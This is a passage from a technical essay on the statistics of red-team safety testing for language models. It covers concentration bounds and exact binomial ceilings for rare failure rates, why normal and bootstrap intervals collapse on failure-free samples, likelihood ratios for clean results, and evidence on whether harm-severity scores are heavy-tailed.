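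It also concerns the upper tail of the estimate. For the lower tail, which a ceiling on average severity needs, we apply the inequality to −Z. The relevant terms are now E′[(Y′ᵢ − Yᵢ)₊²], and since severity is never negative, each is at most E[Y²]. The sum is at most E[Y²]/n, a constant, so

P(Ȳ ≤ μ − t) ≤ exp(−nt²/(4E[Y²])).

This holds for unbounded scores as long as the second moment is finite, which for a Pareto tail means a tail index above 2. To get an upper bound from it, the tester needs a bound on E[Y²] that doesn't come from the sample.

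### Maurer's bound: the expected V plus an interaction term

The Efron-Stein inequality uses the expected value of V. Maurer (2017), in *A Bernstein-type inequality for functions of bounded interaction*, asks when an exponential bound can do the same. An earlier theorem used the largest value that the variance proxy takes over all possible samples, which makes it hard to estimate and often far too big. Maurer proves that if Z never exceeds its average over Xₖ by more than b, for any k, then

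P(Z − E[Z] > t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2E[V] + (2b/3 + J)·t)),

where E[V] is the replacement-form Efron-Stein bound and J measures interaction. To calculate J, change observation k and record the change in Z, then see how much that change itself alters when observation l is different. Square the largest such second difference for each pair k ≠ l, add them up, take the worst case over samples, and take the square root.

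In the previous section's example of the product of two coins, flipping X₁ from −1 to +1 changes X₁X₂ by +2 if X₂ = 1 and by −2 if X₂ = −1. The second difference is therefore 4, and J = √(16 + 16) ≈ 5.7. For a sum or an average, changing one observation has the same effect whatever the others are, so J = 0.

When J is small, the variance proxy stays close to its expected value, so the expected value can replace the worst case. In the proof, the sum of conditional variances satisfies a self-bounding condition with constant J². This condition controls the sum's exponential moments, and Maurer combines that control with the separation step described above.

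For an average, the bound reduces to Bernstein's inequality for sums, which is much older:

P(Ȳ − μ > t) ≤ exp(−nt²/(2σ² + 2ct/3)),

where c is the most by which a score can exceed μ. When failures are rare, σ² is close to p, so for the failure rate this is about as good as the Poisson-like bound. The theorem covers only bounded functions, and b and J are worst cases over all possible samples. Maurer notes, in an application to least-squares regression, that a sample could in principle supply an estimate of the variance term, but it cannot supply b.

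Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2019), in *Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities*, make a similar complaint about this whole family of results: the constants cannot depend on the sample, and reasonable constants typically require a bounded function. They prove an alternative that assumes only independence. For x ≥ 2 and any y > 0 chosen in advance,

|Z − E[Z]| ≤ √(2(V + y)·(1 + log √(1 + V/y))·x)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−x). Here V is semi-empirical: it depends partly on the sample and partly on the unknown distribution. For an average it equals

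V = (1/n²)·Σₖ[(Yₖ − μ)² + σ²].

Because of the σ² term, V cannot fall close to zero when the sample contains no severe failure. In the earlier population, where one prompt in 10,000 has severity 1,000, most samples of 1,000 prompts gave a jackknife variance near 0.00001. This V is never below 0.1, the true variance of the mean. With y = 1/n², the value Kuzborskij and Szepesvári suggest when nothing is known, the 95% half-width in a typical sample is about 2.0, which is valid but wider than Chebyshev's half-width of 1.41. The tester cannot compute either half-width without knowing σ². To get a bound that depends only on the data, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári also assume that losses are bounded.

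### Stability of a learning rule

Machine-learning researchers use leave-one-out stability in a related sense. A learning rule A takes a sample S of n examples and returns a predictor A(S). The loss ℓ(A(S), X) scores that predictor on an example X, and the risk is the expected loss on a fresh example. A rule is stable if deleting one training example hardly changes the loss.

Uniform stability, the strongest version, limits how much the loss can change when one training example is deleted, for every possible sample, deleted example and test example. It gives exponential bounds, but it can't be estimated from a finite sample, and no non-trivial classifier with a zero-or-one loss satisfies it with a useful limit. Weaker versions, which average the change over the data distribution, can be estimated, but they had seemed to give only polynomial bounds. *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for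 L_q Stable Learning Rules* (Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári, 2019) gets exponential bounds from a weaker version by controlling all the moments of the change.

Write ‖W‖ₖ = (E|W|ᵏ)^(1/k), where k is the order of the moment (their q), and let S₋ᵢ be the sample without example i. The stability coefficient of order k is given by

βₖ(n)² = (1/n)·Σᵢ ‖ℓ(A(S), X) − ℓ(A(S₋ᵢ), X)‖ₖ²,

where X is a fresh example. The estimate of the risk is the leave-one-out estimate R̂, which trains on all examples but one, scores the result on that one, and averages over the n choices. There are two assumptions. The coefficients must not increase with n, and there must be constants u and w such that, for every integer k ≥ 1,

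2n·β₄ₖ(n − 1)² + (2/n²)·Σᵢ ‖ℓ(A(S₋ᵢ), Xᵢ)‖₄ₖ² ≤ max(√(ku), kw).

The second condition is their Assumption 2. For losses between 0 and 1, their Theorem 6 then states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|R̂ − risk| ≤ β₁(n) + 4√((n·β₂(n − 1)² + C₁)·log(2/δ)) + C₂·log(2/δ),

with C₁ = 2.2a²u + 1.07a²w² and C₂ = (4/3)(1.46aw + 1/a) for any a > 0 that the user picks.

The proof splits the error into the fluctuation of R̂ around its mean, the fluctuation of the risk around its mean, and the gap between the two means, which is at most β₁(n). For the fluctuations, Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári prove a removal form of the exponential Efron-Stein inequality with V = Σᵢ(Z − Zᵢ)², so the bound needs no fresh draws. The left-hand side of Assumption 2 limits the moments of V, and the right-hand side makes them grow slowly enough for V to be sub-gamma. The removal form requires every difference |Z −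 Zᵢ| to be at most 1. For unbounded losses, Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári use the replacement form, which requires Assumption 2 to hold with its left-hand side multiplied by 4.

### A model under test is a constant learning rule

In a red-team test, the model is already trained. Deleting a prompt from the test set does not alter it, so A returns the same model for every sample. The two losses in the stability coefficient are identical, and βₖ(n) = 0 for every k and n. The leave-one-out estimate becomes the plain average score Ȳ, and the risk becomes μ. All that survives of Assumption 2 is

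(2/n)·‖Y‖₄ₖ² ≤ max(√(ku), kw) for every integer k ≥ 1,

or four times the left-hand side if scores are unbounded.

This condition depends only on the scores. It forces ‖Y‖₄ₖ to grow no faster than √k, which is equivalent to the scores being sub-Gaussian. Scores between 0 and 1 meet the condition because none of their moment norms exceeds 1. Exponentially distributed scores don't meet it because their norms grow in proportion to k. Pareto scores with a tail index of 1.5 or 2.5 fail at k = 1 because their fourth moment is infinite.

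A tester can learn nothing about severity from perfect stability of the model. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári note that even when all the stability coefficients are zero, the error bound stays at least of order 1/√n, because the estimate is noisy whatever the algorithm. Their unbounded example also shows that the condition allows little unboundedness. For ridge regression with a squared loss, they require the fourth power of the response to be sub-gamma. Their sample response is the signed square root of a normal variable, which has much lighter tails than a normal variable.

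The theorem is also a poor choice for a fixed model with bounded scores. For 1,000 prompts scored between 0 and 1, it gives a 95% half-width of about 0.76 if we use only that range and the best value of a, while McDiarmid's inequality gives 0.043.

The stability coefficients matter again if the developer changes the system in response to the test. For example, the developer might add a filter that blocks each failed prompt and its closest copies, and a tester might then rerun the same prompts. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári analyze a classifier of this kind, which repeats a training example's label when a new case is extremely close to it and otherwise gives a fixed default answer. Its error on the training set is always zero and its stability coefficients shrink as n grows, but its true error rate approaches that of the default answer. The leave-one-out estimate still converges to the true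 error rate. Trusting the error on the training set requires a further condition on how much the loss at an example changes when that example is removed.

### Which conditions can a sample check?

A finite sample cannot confirm a condition on the tail. If a distribution of scores satisfies the condition, moving a probability of one in a million to a high enough severity would violate it, and a test of 1,000 prompts would miss the change 99.9% of the time. However, the scoring rule can guarantee bounded differences before the tester draws any prompt, if the judge returns only 0 or 1 or grades on a scale with a fixed maximum. The last column of the table assumes that prompts are independent, but not that differences are guaranteed to be bounded.

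| Result | Condition | Meaning for an average of scores | Can a finite sample check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efron-Stein with Chebyshev | A known limit on the variance | A known limit on σ² | No |
| McDiarmid's inequality | Each observation moves Z by at most cᵢ | A known maximum score | No |
| Self-bounding functions | Differences between 0 and 1 that add up to at most Z | A known maximum score, after rescaling | No |
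| Exponential Efron-Stein inequality | V⁺ has a finite exponential moment | Sub-Gaussian scores for the upper tail; a known limit on E[Y²] for the lower tail | No |
| Bernstein-type bound with interaction term | Known limits b and J | A known maximum score; J = 0 | Not b; given b, a sample can estimate the variance |
| Semi-empirical bound | Independence only, but V contains unknown terms | A known limit on σ² to compute the width | No; the sample supplies only part of V |
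| L_q stability bound | Assumption 2 at every moment order | Sub-Gaussian scores with known constants | No; a sample can estimate some low-order coefficients but not confirm all orders |

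## Do the bounds work for the failure rate itself?

The failure rate meets every stability condition in the previous section, however heavy the severity tail, because each failure adds 1 to the count whether its severity is 1.2 or 4,000. Any positive power of a 0/1 variable equals the variable itself, so every moment of B equals p and every exponential moment is finite. The random variance proxy V⁺ equals (1 − p)·N/n², where N is the number of failures, and never exceeds 1/n. The same reasoning applies to the exceedance rate at any threshold.

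These facts hold however rare failures are. Rarity affects only whether the resulting bound is useful. An upper bound of 4% may be valid, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

### Ceilings for samples A and B

A tester can use a lower-tail bound to put a ceiling on p. For each possible value of p, the bound limits the probability of seeing as few failures as the sample contains. If that limit is below 5%, the tester rules the value out. The ceiling is the largest value not ruled out.

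In Sample A, which has no failures in 1,000 prompts, the estimate is exactly p below the truth. McDiarmid's inequality then limits the probability of such a sample to e^(−2np²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = √(ln 20/(2n)) = 3.9%.

The simplified self-bounding inequality bounds the probability of seeing no failures by e^(−np/2), so the upper limit on the failure rate is 2·ln 20/n, or 0.60%. The inequality's sharper Poisson form lowers the limit to ln 20/n, or 0.30%, which is approximately the 3/n rule. Clopper-Pearson uses the exact probability of no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, and gives 0.299%.

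For k failures in n trials, the Clopper-Pearson ceiling is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 5%. This equals the 95th percentile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the Beta formula to limit the share of attacks that an automated judge misses.

| Basis of the 95% ceiling | Sample A (no failures) | Sample B (three failures) |
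|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev-Cantelli, variance at most 1/(4n) | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| McDiarmid | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Chebyshev-Cantelli, variance p(1 − p)/n | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Exponential Efron-Stein | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Self-bounding, simplified | 0.60% | 1.1% |
| Self-bounding, Poisson form | 0.300% | 0.94% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.299% | 0.77% |

The bounds in the first two rows are poor because they allow for the largest variance a 0/1 variable can have, which occurs at p = ½. The other rows use the variance (or second moment) that goes with each value of p. The tester does not know σ², but the mean of a 0/1 variable determines its variance, so testing a value of p fixes σ² at p(1 − p). With this variance, even Chebyshev-Cantelli gives a better bound than McDiarmid. For average severity, the mean does not determine the variance.

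The gap widens as the test grows, because McDiarmid's ceiling for a clean sample shrinks as 1/√n, while the last five shrink roughly as 1/n. With McDiarmid, it takes about 166,000 clean prompts to reach a ceiling of 0.3% and 150 million to reach 1 in 10,000. Clopper-Pearson reaches 1 in 10,000 with about 30,000.

No valid 95% ceiling on the failure rate can be lower than 0.299% for a sample of 1,000 with no failures. Suppose a rule gave a smaller ceiling, U, for every such sample. If the true rate were just above U, the ceiling would be too low whenever a sample had no failures, which would happen with probability of about (1 − U)ⁿ, or more than 5%. The rule would then cover the true rate less than 95% of the time. A leave-one-out argument can therefore at best match the binomial ceiling here, and the Poisson form very nearly does. The Poisson form is looser in Sample B, where it gives 0.94%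 and the exact calculation gives 0.77%.

The same calculation gives ceilings for exceedance rates. Only one prompt in Sample B had a severity above 10, so the Clopper-Pearson ceiling for that exceedance rate is 0.47%, with no assumption about the tail. Sample A had no failures, so it can't distinguish the rate of severities above 10 from the rate above a million, and the ceiling for both is 0.299%.

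### The L_q stability theorem gives ±0.29

Theorem 6 of Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári is the most elaborate leave-one-out result in the previous section. Below, we apply it to 1,000 prompts under the favorable assumption that p is known to be 0.001.

1. The stability coefficients are zero, so the half-width is 4√(C₁·log(2/δ)) + C₂·log(2/δ). The theorem holds with probability 1 − 2δ. For 95% we need δ = 0.025, and log(2/δ) = log 80 = 4.38.
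2. Since every moment of B equals p, ‖B‖₄ₖ² = p^(1/(2k)). Assumption 2 becomes (2/n)·p^(1/(2k)) ≤ max(√(ku), kw) for every integer k ≥ 1. With u = 0, the smallest w that works is the largest value of (2/n)·p^(1/(2k))/k. This occurs at k = 4 and equals 0.002 × 0.422/4, or about 0.00021.
3. The constants are then C₁ = 1.07a²w² and C₂ = (4/3)(1.46aw + 1/a). Substituting them gives a half-width of 0.00362·a + 5.84/a.
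4. The best choice of a is about 40. Each term is then about 0.146, and the half-width is 0.29.

A tester who saw no failures could therefore conclude that the failure rate is below 29%. The theorem's one-sided version would still give a bound above 20%. A tester who did not know p would have to rule out values one by one, as before, and could not rule out rates as high as about 70%.

The theorem's bound is almost as wide for rare failures as for common ones. Assumption 2 covers all moment orders, and p^(1/(2k)) approaches 1 as k grows, however small p is. The required w falls only as 1/log(1/p), so the half-width would be 0.21 even if the failure rate were known to be one in a million. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári attribute the unfavorable log(2/δ) term partly to their proof, which also has to work for unbounded losses. They leave open whether bounded losses allow a better result. They also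 compare their theorem with an older one for uniformly stable rules, which for a fixed model reduces to √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), or 0.043, about a seventh of 0.29.

### Intervals that collapse on a clean sample

The jackknife, the bootstrap and the normal formula estimate the spread from the sample instead of deriving it from each possible p. Every outcome in Sample A is zero, so the jackknife and the normal formula estimate zero spread. The bootstrap draws new samples of 1,000 from the observed outcomes, with replacement, and measures how the estimate varies between them. These resamples also contain only zeros, however many are drawn. All three methods therefore return the interval [0, 0].

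A sample of n prompts contains no failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the normal interval then misses any true rate above zero. The next table shows the exact coverage of the normal ceiling (the observed rate plus 1.645 standard errors) and the Clopper-Pearson ceiling for 1,000 prompts.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean sample | Coverage of the normal 95% ceiling | Coverage of the Clopper-Pearson 95% ceiling |
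|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 93.4% | 97.1% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5.0% | 80.1% | 95.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 100% |

The upper bound from the normal approximation becomes less reliable as the model gets safer. When the true failure rate is 0.3%, only a quarter of the samples that give too low a bound contain no failures. The rest contain one failure and give a bound of 0.26%.

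The Clopper-Pearson coverage in the last two rows has to be 100%, because the ceiling is never below 0.299% and the true rates are 0.1% or less. For a very safe model, the ceiling depends mainly on how large the test is.

### The dispute over central-limit error bars

The normal formula is based on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended using the theorem as the standard way to put error bars on language-model evaluations, most of which were then reported without them. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated, because the theorem covers any evaluation with finite variance and a large number of questions. His examples are capability benchmarks, in which models score between 63% and 92% on 164 to several thousand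 questions.

A 0/1 score always has finite variance, so the disagreement is about how large a sample the normal formula needs. Bowyer and colleagues argued that benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions are too small. In their main simulation, they drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and generated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. Both the normal and the bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less often than they should. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior did well. The Wilson interval keeps every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate p̂, with the standard error computed from p instead of p̂. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal formula works for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but they decline to name a cutoff because the required sample size depends heavily on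 context.

For rare failures, the important number is np, the expected count of failures. The table above uses 1,000 prompts, well over a few hundred, but at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 the expected count is one and the normal ceiling covers the true rate 63% of the time. Thousands of prompts may not be enough either. Kaur calculates that at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a test of 5,000 prompts finds no failures 60.7% of the time. A developer could follow either side's advice on sample size and still publish an interval of [0, 0] for an unsafe model.

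Later work has mostly agreed with Bowyer and colleagues in rejecting the normal formula. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) uses Wilson intervals for computer-use agents' repeated attempts at one task, to avoid the same collapse. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026), a benchmark of formatting errors, reports a Wilson interval of 97.9% to 100% where all 180 outputs failed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends Wilson for a single rate, based on simulations with samples of fewer than 100. Most bootstrap intervals in those simulations were overconfident, and Arawjo strongly advises against them at these sizes. For comparing two models on the same questions, however, he found an older frequentist interval better than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose. Keller and colleagues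 instead fit statistical models that also estimate each question's difficulty.

The remaining disagreement is about Clopper-Pearson intervals. Bowyer and colleagues call them overly conservative, but *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* describes their extra width as a modest drawback. It reports that Wilson coverage is usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95% but falls to 89% in one extreme case, with 11 observations and a true rate of 0.95.

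The case for the exact method is stronger when a tester needs a safety ceiling. The simulation by Bowyer and colleagues averages coverage over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, so only about 1% of its draws fall below a rate of 1%. That average mostly reflects common failures, so a tester cannot rely on it for a guarantee about a rare one. Arawjo reports worst-case coverage alongside the average for a similar reason. For Sample A, the one-sided Wilson ceiling is 0.27%, compared with 0.299% for Clopper-Pearson. If the true rate were just above 0.27%, the Wilson ceiling would fall below it 6.7% of the time instead of 5%. The Bayesian ceiling with a uniform prior is also 0.299%, though it describes the tester's beliefs given that prior. All three ceilings are much closer to one another than to the normal formula's ceiling of zero.

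### What a clean result proves

Kaur's account of clean results rests on the same probability, (1 − p)ⁿ. Solving it for p gave the ceiling of 0.57% for the 520 AdvBench prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 0.001 would pass those prompts without a failure 59.4% of the time, which Kaur calls the false-certification probability. Fixing p = 0.001 and the probability at 5% gives the number of prompts needed. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same figure for false alerts by a detector of AI-written text:

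n > log(0.05)/log(0.999) = 2,994.2, so n = 2,995.

If a model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts, keeping the chance of false certification below 1% takes about 4,600 prompts. The largest of the eight evaluation suites that Kaur reviews has 2,100. Such a model would complete a suite of that size without a failure 12.2% of the time, and would do the same on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73.1% of the time. For a failure rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough to keep false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, because they can detect common failures, though they are far too small to detect rare ones.

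The 59.4% is the probability of a clean result given a failure rate of 0.001, not the probability that a model with a clean result has that failure rate. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* notes that the guarantee behind the Clopper-Pearson ceiling also requires the tester to fix the number of trials in advance, because deciding when to stop by looking at the results requires a different procedure. Selective reporting is a related danger. A model with a failure rate of 0.001 passes a test of 2,995 prompts 5% of the time. If the developer runs five independent tests of that size and reports only a clean one, the chance that at least one is clean is 23%.

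To measure how far a clean result should change someone's mind, Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model has an elevated failure rate p. Under the second, it has an acceptable rate rp, where r is between 0 and 1. Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, a halving of the failure rate. The likelihood ratio Λ is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For a clean sample,

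Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by Λ gives the odds after the test. With p = 0.001, r = 0.5 and 520 clean prompts, Λ is 0.77. Someone who began at even odds would still put the probability of the elevated rate at 43%.

The next table applies this calculation to three elevated rates, each compared with half that rate. A value below 1 favors the lower rate.

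| Elevated rate | Λ for no failures in 520 | Λ for one failure in 520 | Clean prompts needed for Λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 | 46,049 |

In the first row, even a single failure is evidence for the lower rate, because the two rates predict 5.2 and 2.6 failures. In the last row, a sample with no failures provides almost no evidence, while a single failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. Kaur calculates that, for 520 prompts, a sample with no failures is stronger evidence than a single failure if the higher rate is above about 1 in 750, and weaker evidence below that.

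The number of prompts needed is roughly −ln Λ/(p(1 − r)), so it grows tenfold each time the failure rate falls tenfold. If the largest feasible test has 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of an elevated rate when that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur derives the Λ that a decision requires from the losses that errors would cause. A regulator with the hundred-to-one losses described earlier, starting from even odds, needs Λ = 0.01. That takes 915 clean prompts for a rate of 1 in 100, and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000.

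More discriminating attacks can reduce these numbers. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then gives Λ = 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison of 1 in 1,000 with half that rate. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, Λ would be 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, which is much weaker evidence. The tester therefore needs both success rates to judge the evidence from a failed campaign. This means trying the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous capability and estimating how often it succeeds against acceptable models. Each full campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

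Unlike the Clopper-Pearson ceiling of 0.57%, the likelihood ratio depends on assumed failure rates. If the acceptable model never fails (r = 0), the same 520 clean prompts give Λ = 0.59 for an elevated rate of 0.001. If the acceptable model's rate is nine-tenths of the elevated one, they give 0.95. Kaur takes the rates from sparse published estimates, applies the same ones to every suite, and calls them "defensible rather than authoritative." The broad conclusion, that existing suites are adequate at 1 in 100 and inadequate at 1 in 10,000, holds for any plausible choice of rates, but the individual ratios depend on rates that nobody has measured. Both the ratio and the ceiling also assume that prompts are independent and come from the relevant population, which Kaur doubts is true of real benchmarks.

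## Are harm-severity scores really unbounded and heavy-tailed?

The failure rate meets the stability conditions whatever the severities are. Whether average severity meets them depends on the scale. A judge's grade has a maximum, but the harm an output could do in the world may not. A red-team output usually harms nobody because only the tester reads it, so a tester who wants severity in deaths or dollars has to forecast what would have happened if a real user had received it.

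### Grades have a maximum

The simplest grade is a yes-or-no label, whose average is the failure rate. The StrongREJECT benchmark uses a finer one. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), a judge model records whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1 if so, 0 if not) and rates how convincing (c) and how specific (s) it is, each from 1 to 5. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) gives the formula that combines them:

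score = (1 − r) · (c + s − 2)/8.

The score runs from 0 to 1. That study counts anything above 0 as a failure and uses 0.5 as the threshold for higher severity. However, the formula measures the quality of the answer, regardless of what the answer is for. Convincing, specific guides to shoplifting and to making a nerve agent both score 1.

Other scales grade the consequences. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates potential harm to a user from 1 (negligible) to 7 (catastrophic). *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025) uses a scale from 1 to 10 and reserves 10 for acts that could cause existential harm. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual scale for software flaws, also stops at 10.

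A variable with a maximum cannot have a power-law tail, so the average of any of these grades avoids the heavy-tail problem, and McDiarmid's inequality applies directly. On the seven-point scale, with 1,000 independent prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound is 0.23 points above the sample average.

### What the top grade hides

That bound is valid for the average grade, but the grade captures little of the size of the worst harms. In *Safe for Whom?*, grade 7 covers death, permanent disability and complete financial ruin. An answer that leads one person to a fatal overdose gets a 7, and an answer that helped kill 10,000 people could not get a higher grade. Replacing the first answer with the second would not change the average grade, its leave-one-out differences or its confidence interval.

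Averages of grades can also mislead when no grade is at the top of the scale. In a post on its safeguards for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for techniques that get a model to help with hacking. It runs from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the last. If the factor is five, two jailbreaks at level 2 have the same average level as one at level 1 and one at level 3, but the first pair represents 25 + 25 = 50 units of harm and the second represents 5 + 125 = 130.

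If grades are roughly logarithms of harm, they can have a light tail while the harm has a heavy one. Let the harm be 10ᴳ, where G is a grade with no top, and suppose that each further grade is q times less likely to be exceeded. Then P(G > g) = q^(−g), which is an exponential tail. For the harm itself,

P(10ᴳ > s) = s^(−α), with α = log₁₀ q,

which is a Pareto tail. If q is less than 10, α is below 1 and the mean harm is infinite, because each extra grade multiplies the harm by ten and divides its probability by less than ten. Capping the grade at 4 or 7 removes this problem from the data by discarding the part of the scale where most of the expected harm lies.

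### Tails of comparable losses

Losses measured in natural units, such as money, people affected or deaths, have no top grade. Researchers have estimated tail indices for many of these losses, and a large share of the estimates are below 1, which means a heavier tail than in the earlier worked cases, where α was 1.5 or 2.5. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect estimates from insurance, banking and disaster research. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, analyze a commercial database of cyber incidents. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, use insurance claims.

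| Losses | Data or method | Tail index α | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incidents, in dollars | 3,792 losses, 2008–2020; Hill estimator | mostly below 0.5 | Malavasi and colleagues |
| Cyber incidents, other studies | Published estimates | 0.6–0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Cyber incidents, by number of victims | Claims from 2020–2024, linked to known catastrophes | about 0.70–0.85 | Henderson and colleagues |
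| Banks' operational losses | Eight business lines; Basel Committee data | 0.7–1.2 | Chen and Wang |
| Nuclear power accidents | Published estimates | 0.6–0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Wildfire suppression costs in Alberta | Hill estimator, roughly the largest 5% | 0.85 | Chen and Wang |
| Earthquake losses | Seismic theory | 0.6–1.5 | Chen and Wang |

The Hill estimator measures how far, on a logarithmic scale, the largest losses lie above a chosen threshold. Malavasi and colleagues computed it for a range of thresholds and concluded that cyber losses mostly have an infinite mean, regardless of industry or kind of incident. For example, the 113 losses from unauthorized data collection have a median of $0.45 million and a mean of $54.69 million. Their standard deviation and skewness imply that a single loss of about $5 billion made up roughly four-fifths of the total. Sample B, where one prompt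 supplied over 90% of the average, is not extreme by comparison.

The lowest estimates of α may be unreliable. Malavasi and colleagues could use fewer than 3% of the 132,126 events in the database, because the rest lacked a disclosed loss or details of the company. Firms are reluctant to disclose incidents, so the disclosed losses may not be typical. Low thresholds also include ordinary losses, and a wide spread among those can make α look smaller than it is in the tail.

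Henderson and colleagues found that events become 5 to 7 times less likely with each tenfold increase in size, which corresponds to the range of α in the table. They used the number of victims as a proxy for money lost, so the estimate depends on how closely the two are related. Extrapolating, they expect an event 100 times as large as the largest catastrophe of 2020–2024 about once in 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion.

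Six of the eight tail indices for banks' operational losses were below 1, but only two were significantly below 1 at the 95% level. The evidence for very heavy tails is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an infinite mean in any particular dataset. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that infinite-mean models fit these losses better overall, but that nobody can be sure such a model generated real data.

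### Infinite means in a finite world

There is only so much money to lose, and no disaster can kill more people than are alive. Chen and Wang accept this and still defend infinite-mean models, because they often describe the available data better. They warn that putting a bound on the model can give varying or even misleading results. A short calculation shows how. Let S have a Pareto tail starting at 1, and let any loss above a limit M count as M. The mean is then

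E[min(S, M)] = 1 + ∫₁ᴹ s^(−α) ds.

| Limit M | Mean with α = 0.7 | Mean with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 2.94 |
| 1 million | 208 | 3.00 |
| 1 billion | 1,668 | 3.00 |

The limit M hardly affects the mean when α = 1.5, but when α = 0.7 the mean, though finite for every M, grows about eightfold with each thousandfold increase in M. A tester who knows only that harm has some finite limit therefore knows almost nothing about its average. Knowing a specific limit makes inference possible, but confidence intervals widen as that limit grows.

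Researchers have disputed the use of such limits for pandemic deaths. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics over about 2,500 years and found an extremely fat tail. They kept the risk finite with a transformation that holds the number of deaths below the world population. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) reanalyzed the same data and found no evidence for a power law. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss is normal, fitted the tail as well or better, and its mean is finite without any limit on deaths. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) calls Cirillo and Taleb's transformation ad hoc and unphysical. It argues that the real difficulty is the shortage of data in the tail, where the competing models differ.

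*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) fitted several distributions to the number of records exposed in hacks since 2014. A lognormal distribution and a Pareto distribution with an upper limit both fitted well, and the data could not distinguish them. The natural maximum is in the tens of billions of records, which is not far above the observed range, since breaches of more than a billion have already happened. For deaths or financial damage from an AI failure, the gap between what testers have seen and what is physically possible is far larger.

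A lognormal distribution has a finite mean and variance, but a power law may not. The exponential Efron-Stein inequality can't bound the upper tail in either case, because neither distribution has a finite exponential moment. The lower-tail bound would still hold, given a known upper limit on E[Y²].

### How little the AI incident record shows

The losses above come from neighboring fields. AI incident records are mostly unsuitable for estimating a tail. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 severity ratings, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and three ways the harm could arise. The ratings are ordinal, so they rank harms but don't give the ratios between levels that a tail index requires.

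*RiskNet* (2026) reports a power law with an exponent of about 2.53 for the number of news articles per AI incident, based on 54,386 clusters of articles. Article counts measure press attention, and a frightening incident with no victims can attract more coverage than a costly one that a company settles quietly.

The databases also define incidents differently and omit many of them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's monitor has a separate category for hazards that could plausibly lead to an incident. It also describes the underreporting of AI harms as systemic. If small harms go unreported more often than large ones, the average recorded severity will be too high. If companies conceal their worst failures, the tail will look too light.

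*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that incidents per unit of use are becoming rarer while the largest possible loss per incident is rising. It forecasts that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if developers make little effort to control tail risks. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) takes its loss sizes from other fields, ranging from small customer-service disputes to billion-dollar disruptions of payment systems, and uses them only to check that its severity scale is plausible. Neither paper estimates a tail index for harm caused by AI. A tester who uses a tail index of 0.7 because cyber losses have that index is assuming that AI failures resemble cyber incidents. That assumption is reasonable for an AI agent that breaks into computer networks but much weaker for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

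### What system cards report

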